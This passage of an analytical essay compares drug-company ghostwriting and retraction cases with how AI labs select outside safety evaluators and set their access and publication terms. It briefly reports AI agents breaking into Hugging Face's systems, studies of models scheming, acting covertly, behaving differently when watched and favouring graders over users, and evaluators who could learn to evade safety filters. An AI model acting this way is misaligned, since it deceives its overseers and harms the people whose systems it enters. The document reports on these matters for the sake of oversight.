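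Bosch and colleagues liked the theory but doubted that any law firm would take such a case for so little money. They suggested that patients already suing a manufacturer over an injury should add the guest authors as defendants. Under American law, a person who gives false information can be liable for physical harm to people who rely on it, and these patients' doctors had relied on the articles, directly or through colleagues. Having seen only the company's summary of the data would not be a defense. Adding a defendant to an existing suit costs little, and the damages could be large.

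By 2012 plaintiffs had begun to sue communications companies, but Bosch and his co-authors knew of no suit against a guest author. It would be difficult to prove that a particular doctor's prescription depended on a particular article, which is also why nobody has measured the effect of ghostwritten articles on prescribing.

Stern and Lemmens's second proposal, aimed at companies, rests on a 1944 Supreme Court decision. In 1926 employees of Hartford-Empire wrote an article praising their company's method of moulding glass and got the president of a glass workers' union to sign it. Hartford used the article to win a patent and then, on appeal, a lawsuit against a competitor, Hazel-Atlas. The article's origin came to light when Hartford had to disclose its files in an antitrust case. Hartford argued that the article's claims were true, but the Court answered that "Truth needs no disguise."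 It overturned the earlier judgment as a fraud on the court and nullified the patent.

On this reasoning, a drug company that won a case by citing an article it had secretly written could have that win overturned. That would make ghostwritten articles less useful in court, though companies could still use them to persuade doctors.

### Study 329 after the documents came out

The article on Study 329 remains published after a settlement, a reanalysis and a lawsuit. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, which included unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents and an allegation that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article on Study 329. The article was not changed after the settlement.

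In 2015 Jureidini and others published a reanalysis of the original trial data, which GSK had supplied, in *The BMJ*. They found that paroxetine was no better than placebo on any outcome specified in the trial's plan, and that it increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour, as Psychiatric News reports in *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* This is stronger evidence than almost any retraction rests on, because it concerns the result and comes from the trial's own data. The journal that published the original article still did not mark it.

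In September 2025 the lawyer George Murgatroyd, who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued the journal's owner, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, and its publisher, Elsevier. He asked a court in Washington, DC to make them retract the article. Twenty-two days later the journal published an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of a possible problem. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that Murgatroyd and Jureidini both thought the suit had prompted the notice. The academy would not discuss an ongoing review. The timing supports their view, since the journal had resisted requests to retract for years.

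The notice does not specify the concerns. Peter Doshi, a senior editor at *The BMJ*, called it "devoid of detail" and asked who was conducting the review and whether the journal would publish the findings. The article's authors have denied that anyone ghostwrote it.

Murgatroyd bought copies of the article, for $41.50 from the journal and $33.39 from Elsevier, and sued under a consumer protection law. His case resembles Stern and Lemmens's idea that readers who pay for a download can claim to have been cheated, although he sued the publisher and not the authors. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) reports that Judge Robert Okun dismissed the case on 24 March 2026. He ruled that Murgatroyd had no standing because a journal article was not a consumer good, meaning something that people normally use for personal, household or family purposes.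 The judge did not decide whether the article was misleading, and he left Murgatroyd free to sue again on other grounds.

Five days before the ruling, Murgatroyd asked the US National Library of Medicine, in his *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026), to reconsider whether it should keep indexing the journal. He then filed a second suit, which no longer sought a retraction. According to Demasi, in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*, he now wants Elsevier to attach a corrective notice that customers would see before they pay for the article. This smaller demand would leave the article in place with a warning that explains what is wrong with it, which the expression of concern does not do.

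### The glyphosate review

A review of glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sold as Roundup, was retracted more quickly once somebody asked. Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published it in 2000 in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, also an Elsevier journal, and concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and people with lymphoma sued Monsanto.

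Their lawsuit made internal emails public in 2017. In one, a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the review continued to be cited in research, policy documents and Wikipedia, mostly without warning to readers. The review was among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate.

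Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral student in New Zealand, and the historian Naomi Oreskes traced those citations and wrote to the journal's editors on 25 July 2025. Martin van den Berg, the co-editor who handled the case, said it was the first complaint he had received. The editors investigated for a month, and the retraction notice appeared online in November. Van den Berg's two main reasons were that Monsanto's employees had apparently helped to write the article without being named as authors, and that its conclusions on cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies although other studies existed.

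Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the article's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists. The thanks were for contributing to "exposure assessments" and to discussions, so a reader would not learn that the scientists had written any of the text. Williams's college said in 2017 that it found no evidence that he broke its policy on ghostwriting. The email deserves more weight than the college's finding, because it was written to colleagues by someone who was recalling events they were in a position to know about and had no reason to invent them. It does not show how much the three authors changed.

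In July 2026 more than 60 scientists called for the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal's notice identifies no fraud or scientific error. They say that Williams, Kroes and Munro had disclosed the limits on their access to company data, and that later expert panels and regulators, who saw all the studies, reached similar conclusions. They regard retracting a paper without scientific flaws as censorship.

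The signatories include many emeritus professors, two people from Dow and several from the consulting firm Exponent. One signatory, the toxicologist Helmut Greim, had a more direct interest. A month earlier, Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported that the publisher Taylor & Francis was looking into a 2015 review that he led. The review appeared in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, whose current and previous editors also signed.

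Their interests do not make the argument wrong, and they are right that nobody has shown the review's conclusion to be false. Other regulators' agreement is good evidence about glyphosate, but it does not show that the review was independent. Readers cited it as the judgement of three independent toxicologists, and if Monsanto's staff wrote it, they were citing the manufacturer. A retraction for that reason means the paper should no longer be relied on, and whether glyphosate causes cancer has to be judged from the other studies. Many readers will still take the retraction as a verdict on the chemical.

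The Study 329 article remains in print, although researchers have shown from the trial data that its conclusion was wrong. The glyphosate review was retracted because of how it was written. The evidence would suggest the opposite outcomes. Both journals have the same publisher, so the difference probably lies with the editors. Van den Berg, who took over long after the review appeared and had no part in accepting it, acted within months. Publishers also differ. Jonas Oppenlaender, a researcher at the University of Oulu, compared nine large publishers and found that their retraction rates differed by two orders of magnitude. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Elsevier had the lowest rate of the nine and was the most likely to reinstate an article it had retracted.

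## How AI labs choose outside researchers and what terms they set

AI labs mainly involve outside researchers by inviting safety evaluators to test their models, giving scientists early access, and writing papers with outsiders or paying for research that outsiders publish. No court has released files on these arrangements like those from Wyeth and Merck. The record as of late 2026 consists of terms that the labs and researchers have published, their statements to reporters, and a few accounts from unnamed sources. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safety practices, and that lawsuit could eventually reveal internal emails.

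### Tests before release

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model for a few days before its release. The lab chose the evaluators. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR measures what AI models can do without human help, and Apollo studies whether models deceive the people who build them. OpenAI had given its testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates.

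Outside researchers can evaluate some AI models without the developer's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations, marking those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "Partnership" and an evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as "No company involvement". The Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on their own servers, so nobody can test one before release without their consent.

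The labs also decided how long a test could last. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that checks what models know about dangerous biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, testing often needs 20 or more business days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

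Some agreements gave a lab a say over the published report. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating labs approved only which non-public information METR could disclose. The first arrangement is much broader, because approving a whole post lets a lab object to its wording and conclusions as well as to the disclosure of non-public information. METR did not report that OpenAI had objected to the wording or conclusions.

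### The September pledges

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab, to have access equivalent to an employee's.

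By then both companies had promised something similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the lab to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A lab has good reason to want that time if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. OpenAI also said that outsiders could assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside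 groups test its models during training*).

Anthropic named a partner sooner, choosing Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture also has a contract to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention this possible conflict of interest. Accenture referred NPR to those releases, and Anthropic did not respond. The evaluators may well do honest work, but their parent company has a commercial reason to want good news about Anthropic's models.

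### The October talks over who controls publication

The pledges did not specify who would have final say over a report. In October, two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both labs had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, and had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

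The labs reportedly feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One source said the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings, said information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

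Both companies disputed the account, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. Anthropic said that seeking significant control did not describe *all* of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Reuters does not report which group Faculty belongs to. Under this policy, new evaluators have less freedom, and they know that a good relationship with Anthropic could earn them more.

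OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. That may describe what OpenAI wanted in October, but it doesn't fit METR's June post, which OpenAI's staff had to approve.

The strongest evidence in the Reuters report is a contract its reporters saw, which barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Reuters notes that technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts, but this one differs because the evaluator's job is to inform the public.

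### The November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI chose all four and negotiated separately with each.

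| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; agreed models, periods and employees only | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
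| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | One report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs, finding faults and fixing them | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Alignment refers to whether a model does what its developers intend.

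The details of Apollo's terms come mostly from its own statements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions.

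Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so that employee cannot warn Apollo about a problem without the company knowing. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the terms at length, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

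Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete published terms. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

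Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo had warned in September that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before a model is released. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, including these results, and will make the final decision in any dispute. The committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing, although Transluce describes it as independent.

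Transluce is not accepting payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and workspace. METR said in an earlier report that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. Other assessors may have different arrangements, since OpenAI's general terms, as Stan Ventures paraphrases them, allow funding or subsidised computing as long as neither depends on the results.

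METR can set its own priorities within the one training run, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, depends on an agreement about its scope.

In practice, Goodfire was a technical partner, while the other three groups OpenAI engaged were assessors. OpenAI described its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, and the blogger thezvi thought this looked like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping OpenAI find faults in its models is useful, but it doesn't tell the public whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

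### Whether this was employee-like access

Transluce accepted the terms but still wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that employees "tell you what you're missing".

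Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired accused the company of retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised far more. The three may hold a grudge, but they saw the negotiations, and their account agrees with the published terms.

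OpenAI answered that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. thezvi was more favourable, describing the four assessors as credible partners doing valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow.

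OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord that AI executives signed in September. But the accord is voluntary, and Reuters notes that it did not specify how independent reviews should work.

Apollo itself complained within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes an early December social media post in which its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, Chen said that the assessors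 had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Chen meant OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is still only one stage in the training of one model. Apollo could learn a lot from that run about whether training rewarded a model for working against its developers, but much less about whether models had tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them, which Apollo had also agreed to assess.

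Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which requests it would refuse. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, which Apollo's terms at least allow it to publish.

### What evaluators leave out themselves

Published terms show what a lab may remove from a report, but not what evaluators soften or omit before the lab asks. The best evidence on this comes from a report on the Hugging Face attack that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published in August 2026.

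OpenAI first gave the researchers two days on site, but they ended up with six over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

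METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. But according to Reuters, they also said that their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents.

This statement is unusually good evidence because the researchers had nothing to gain from making it. They described a worry about the public interest as much as their own, since a harsh report might persuade other labs to keep outsiders away after the next incident, and the public might then know less. Whatever the motive, the report is milder than it might have been, and nobody outside can tell by how much. The statement does not identify a finding that the researchers changed or show that OpenAI asked them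 to hold back.

METR has disclosed other pressures too. It wrote in an earlier report that its work with non-public models and the free computing it received "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shared a research centre with some lab employees, and some people on that evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR says it has since adopted a conflict of interest policy. Few other organisations in this section have disclosed as much, so METR may look more compromised only because it has been more candid.

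Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Apollo's own position supports his claim. In September it called for access equivalent to an employee's, and seven weeks later it joined a pilot that offered much less.

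### The labs' reasons

The labs give security as their main reason for limiting access. Evaluators who see how a lab trains its models could pass on valuable methods, even unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues, who want more outside access, accept that someone who reviews several companies might carry unspoken know-how from one to the next. They add that an evaluator who can examine a lab's safety filters learns how to get around them. A leak of that information could help criminals.

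They think the labs can mostly manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, logs of who opened which files, and secure rooms for reading documents. OpenAI already has its assessors work on site. Security is a good reason to control where evaluators work and what they take away, but a weaker reason to choose which employees they may speak to, since those conversations take place inside the building with people who already know the secrets.

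A ban on working for two labs at once would also leave evaluation organisations with few other labs to work with if they turned down one lab's terms, since each could embed staff at only one lab at a time. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide.

Limited staff time probably also explains why some tests are short, though not why labs schedule them so close to release. A lab's engineers have to prepare the access, answer questions and check the report, often in the weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and that agreed standards would save time on negotiating terms.

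The labs also need people who know the field. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invited outside experts to confirm its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. Robin Bloomfield, founder of a British firm that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the labs. A lab that considered only people with no previous contact with it would find few who could do the work.

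These reasons are real, but none requires the lab to choose the researchers itself. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Several of these writers run evaluation organisations and could benefit from a system that took the choice away from the labs, but the November agreements fit most of their description. Kalkar and colleagues also note that an Illinois law will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Until such laws take effect, a lab can decline to work with an evaluator it doesn't like.

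### Scientists with early access

Labs also invite scientists to find out what a model can do for research. In November 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and colleagues published *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of short case studies in mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology and materials science. His coauthors included other OpenAI employees and academics such as the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers.

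The paper presents cases in which GPT-5 contributed new steps to ongoing research, including four new mathematical results that the human authors checked. It also describes where the model fell short. The author list makes OpenAI's involvement plain, and readers don't need to trust the company to accept the mathematical results, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who paid for it.

The cases can't show how often the model helps. A scientist who spent a week with GPT-5 and got nowhere had no new result to contribute, just as doctors whose patients did badly on paroxetine had no reason to expect help with a case report. A company that wants to show what its model can do will also tend to approach scientists who are curious about the model. The paper is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 could do these things when experts used it, but poor evidence of what an ordinary researcher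 should expect. To estimate that, someone would have to recruit scientists regardless of their enthusiasm and report every attempt.

### Joint papers and paid research

Apollo and OpenAI had written papers together before Apollo became an embedded evaluator. In September 2025 they published a study of scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI had trained its models not to act covertly, and Apollo helped test whether the training worked. The models took far fewer covert actions after the training, but they often recognised that they were being tested, which made the improvement hard to interpret.

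Two later joint projects reached conclusions that OpenAI probably would not have wanted in its advertising. According to Apollo Research, one found that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated or overseen. The other found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what their graders prefer over what users ask for.

These papers and Meinke's public complaint in December are evidence against the idea that co-authorship with a lab leads to favourable findings. Still, Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages the behaviour that the two organisations studied together. Apollo knows the subject better than almost anyone, but it also has published work and a relationship to protect. Its announcement of the pilot describes the earlier collaboration, so readers can take its expertise and these interests into account.

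OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems on which labs test their models, was less open at first. Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned the problems from dozens of mathematicians and announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged the funding in December, at about the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved roughly a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

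Many of the mathematicians had not known about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

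Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI cheated. But people who read about o3's record score in December 2024 generally thought FrontierMath was an independent exam, when OpenAI had paid for the questions and could see most of the answers. Epoch also planned to withhold some problems from OpenAI, which was a better safeguard than the verbal agreement because scores on problems OpenAI has never seen don't depend on trusting its word.

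## Which lessons from drug companies apply to AI labs

No public document or statement shows an AI lab drafting a report that outside researchers then signed. Other parts of the drug companies' system have counterparts at the labs, some closer than others. In the table, "documented" means that contracts, published terms or the parties' own statements confirm the similarity, and "plausible" means that it fits the evidence but is unconfirmed.

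| Step | Drug companies | AI labs | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the researcher | Parke-Davis looked for doctors who already favoured its drug | OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators | Documented for the power to choose, plausible for choosing sympathetic people |
| Holding the data | Companies analysed the trials and may have shown authors only a summary | Labs decide what outsiders see of training and internal models | Documented |
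| Drafting the text | Hired writers drafted articles that professors signed | Evaluators write their own reports | Absent |
| Paying | Companies paid speaking fees and research grants | Some evaluators refuse payment but accept free computing; Anthropic's evaluator belongs to a firm that promotes its tools | Documented in some cases, absent in others |
| Cutting the text | Many trial contracts let the company review or disapprove the manuscript | Labs can redact reports, and OpenAI had to approve one METR post | Documented, though usually narrower |
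| Gaining from the result | A favourable article helped to sell the drug | A reassuring report helps the lab, but the report may find faults | Plausible, but weaker |

### Where the likeness is close and where it fails

The drug industry's record gives good reason to care about who picks the evaluators, even if everyone is honest. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the company misled the field without changing anyone's mind, by funding researchers whose methods already suited it. A lab could unintentionally do something similar if it preferred evaluators who run quick automated tests to those who want to read months of training records.

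There is no evidence that any lab picks evaluators for their leniency. OpenAI's choice of Apollo, which had already helped to publish awkward findings about OpenAI's models, is some evidence against it. A better test, which will take years, is whether labs stop inviting evaluators who criticise them, much as drug companies cancelled Winkle's contracts.

Outside testing is a much better check on the product an AI lab sells than on how the lab made it. A researcher who doubts a drug can test it on patients without the manufacturer's help, though that may take a large publicly funded trial like CAST. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) contrasts this with social media, where only the platform holds the data that researchers need. AI falls between the two. Anyone with an account can question a released model for far less than a drug trial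 costs, so outsiders have a good chance of catching a false claim about how it behaves. But they can't examine its training data, or a version that the lab uses only internally, without the lab's permission.

The lack of evidence for ghostwriting at AI labs is not very reassuring. Wyeth's ghostwriting was also hidden until a court released the files, and no court has released a comparable archive from an AI lab. The closest known cases are the METR post that OpenAI's staff had to approve and the edits that METR and Redwood made to their report on the Hugging Face attack after hearing from OpenAI. In both cases the evaluators wrote the text and told readers about the company's part, which Wyeth's guest authors didn't do.

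A stronger reason to doubt that labs ghostwrite evaluations is that evaluators would gain little from it. A professor who signed a drug company's finished review got a publication for a few hours' work. An evaluation organisation exists to do its own testing, and its reputation would suffer badly if people learned that a lab had done the work. The risk is probably higher for academics who get early access to a model and write about it alongside their main research, because a lab's offer to draft the paper would save them time. The joint papers published so far name the lab's employees as authors, so readers can at least see that the lab took part.

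METR and Transluce refuse payment, which removes an obvious conflict of interest but leaves a less obvious one. Wyeth's guest authors gained a publication instead of a fee, and evaluators gain access, which the lab can withdraw. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. METR and Redwood admitted to a similar worry, although theirs was that labs would stop inviting anyone.

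AI labs mostly have narrower rights over the text of outside evaluators' reports than drug companies had over articles on their trials. OpenAI, for example, is not allowed to cut a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable. Evaluators have also told readers about the labs' rights, while most articles on drug trials did not mention the companies' rights.

AI labs differ most from drug companies in their interest in the result. Wyeth commissioned reviews to sell hormones, so a review that questioned hormones was no use to it. A safety evaluation is supposed to look for faults, and a lab that invites one may have to explain the findings to customers, regulators and competitors. A lab that invites nobody avoids this. Labs that invite evaluators deserve some credit, but they also have a motive to keep the assessment small. Some alarming findings don't hurt a lab, because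 evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities also shows that it is powerful.

### Meta's election studies

Meta's research on the 2020 American election falls between the drug trials and the AI assessments. It is unusually well documented because an observer followed it for three years and published his conclusions.

In August 2020 Facebook, now Meta, announced that its staff would work with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes. Facebook (2020) said it had not selected them. Social Science One, an academic group that had worked with the company on access to its data, chose the two leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, according to its announcement, *New Data, New Datasets, New Research Projects*. Stroud and Tucker then chose the other 15.

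The terms were stricter than those in most drug trials. The academics took no money from the company, and both they and the company's researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The company could review papers and remove confidential or personal information but could not reject them. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the resulting papers, discloses that the company paid the costs of the research, such as recruiting participants and collecting data. Foundations and universities paid for the academics' assistants and time away from teaching.

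The company also invited the observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He attended 350 online meetings, interviewed Meta's researchers and the academic team 41 times, spoke to other Meta employees and outside experts, and read emails and drafts. In 2023, when the first four papers appeared, he published his assessment, *Independence by Permission*, in *Science*. He called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and academics.

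In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), Wagner told Justin Hendrix that the academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers, but never had the raw data on individual users. Academics who work with platforms often get such data by becoming temporary employees. This group refused to do that or to take Meta's money, in order to stay independent, so they checked the code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen instead.

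One team wanted data on who followed whom and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether there had been a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

The OpenAI assessors could easily run into the same problem. Apollo and Transluce may report what OpenAI refuses to show them, which is a useful safeguard, but they won't request records they don't know exist, and readers won't learn that those records were missing. Because OpenAI limits which employees Apollo may speak to, Apollo is also less likely to hear about such records by chance.

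Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the experiments that changed people's feeds to find small effects, and they recommended finishing these first. Wagner points out that this may have been innocent, because experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. But the order meant that the public first heard mainly about small effects. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises one experiment in which people who saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not measurably change.

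Meta then interpreted the findings for the public. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said that they added to evidence that the platforms' key features did not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected, and Wagner agreed, since no serious researcher had claimed that social media was the only cause. Meta also said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout", a stronger claim than Wagner's verdict supports. Even a company that cannot edit a paper can issue a press release about it, which more people may read than the paper itself.

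Heiss and Freiling report that Facebook significantly changed its algorithm during the study period, which may have reduced divisive content. This was the study's most serious scientific problem, and it came to light later. If the changes did reduce divisive content, the ordinary feed used as the comparison was milder than usual, and the experiment may have understated the algorithm's normal effects. The researchers who ran the study acknowledged that the changes could have affected their results. AI evaluators face a similar risk if a lab alters a model or its safety filters during a test without telling them.

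Wagner noted that the project used only scholars already connected with Social Science One, whom Meta had arguably "pre-vetted." But some were longtime critics of the company, whereas Parke-Davis looked for enthusiasts. Meta gave up more control over who took part than OpenAI has, but it gave up little control over the data and kept the power to end the arrangement. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, there was no equivalent partnership for the 2024 election, and Meta had made its platforms harder to study.

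The work was also slow. Facebook had expected the first papers in mid-2021, and Iyer's list, updated in May 2025, has six of the 17 planned papers. An AI lab may replace a model several times in that period, so an evaluation that took this long would describe a product few people still used.

### Which step each proposal would fix

Apollo's September 2026 call to give outsiders the same access as employees would do the most to reduce labs' control over which data outsiders see. Employees can look around, so they find records they would not have known to request. But a lab would still choose which outsiders received this access.

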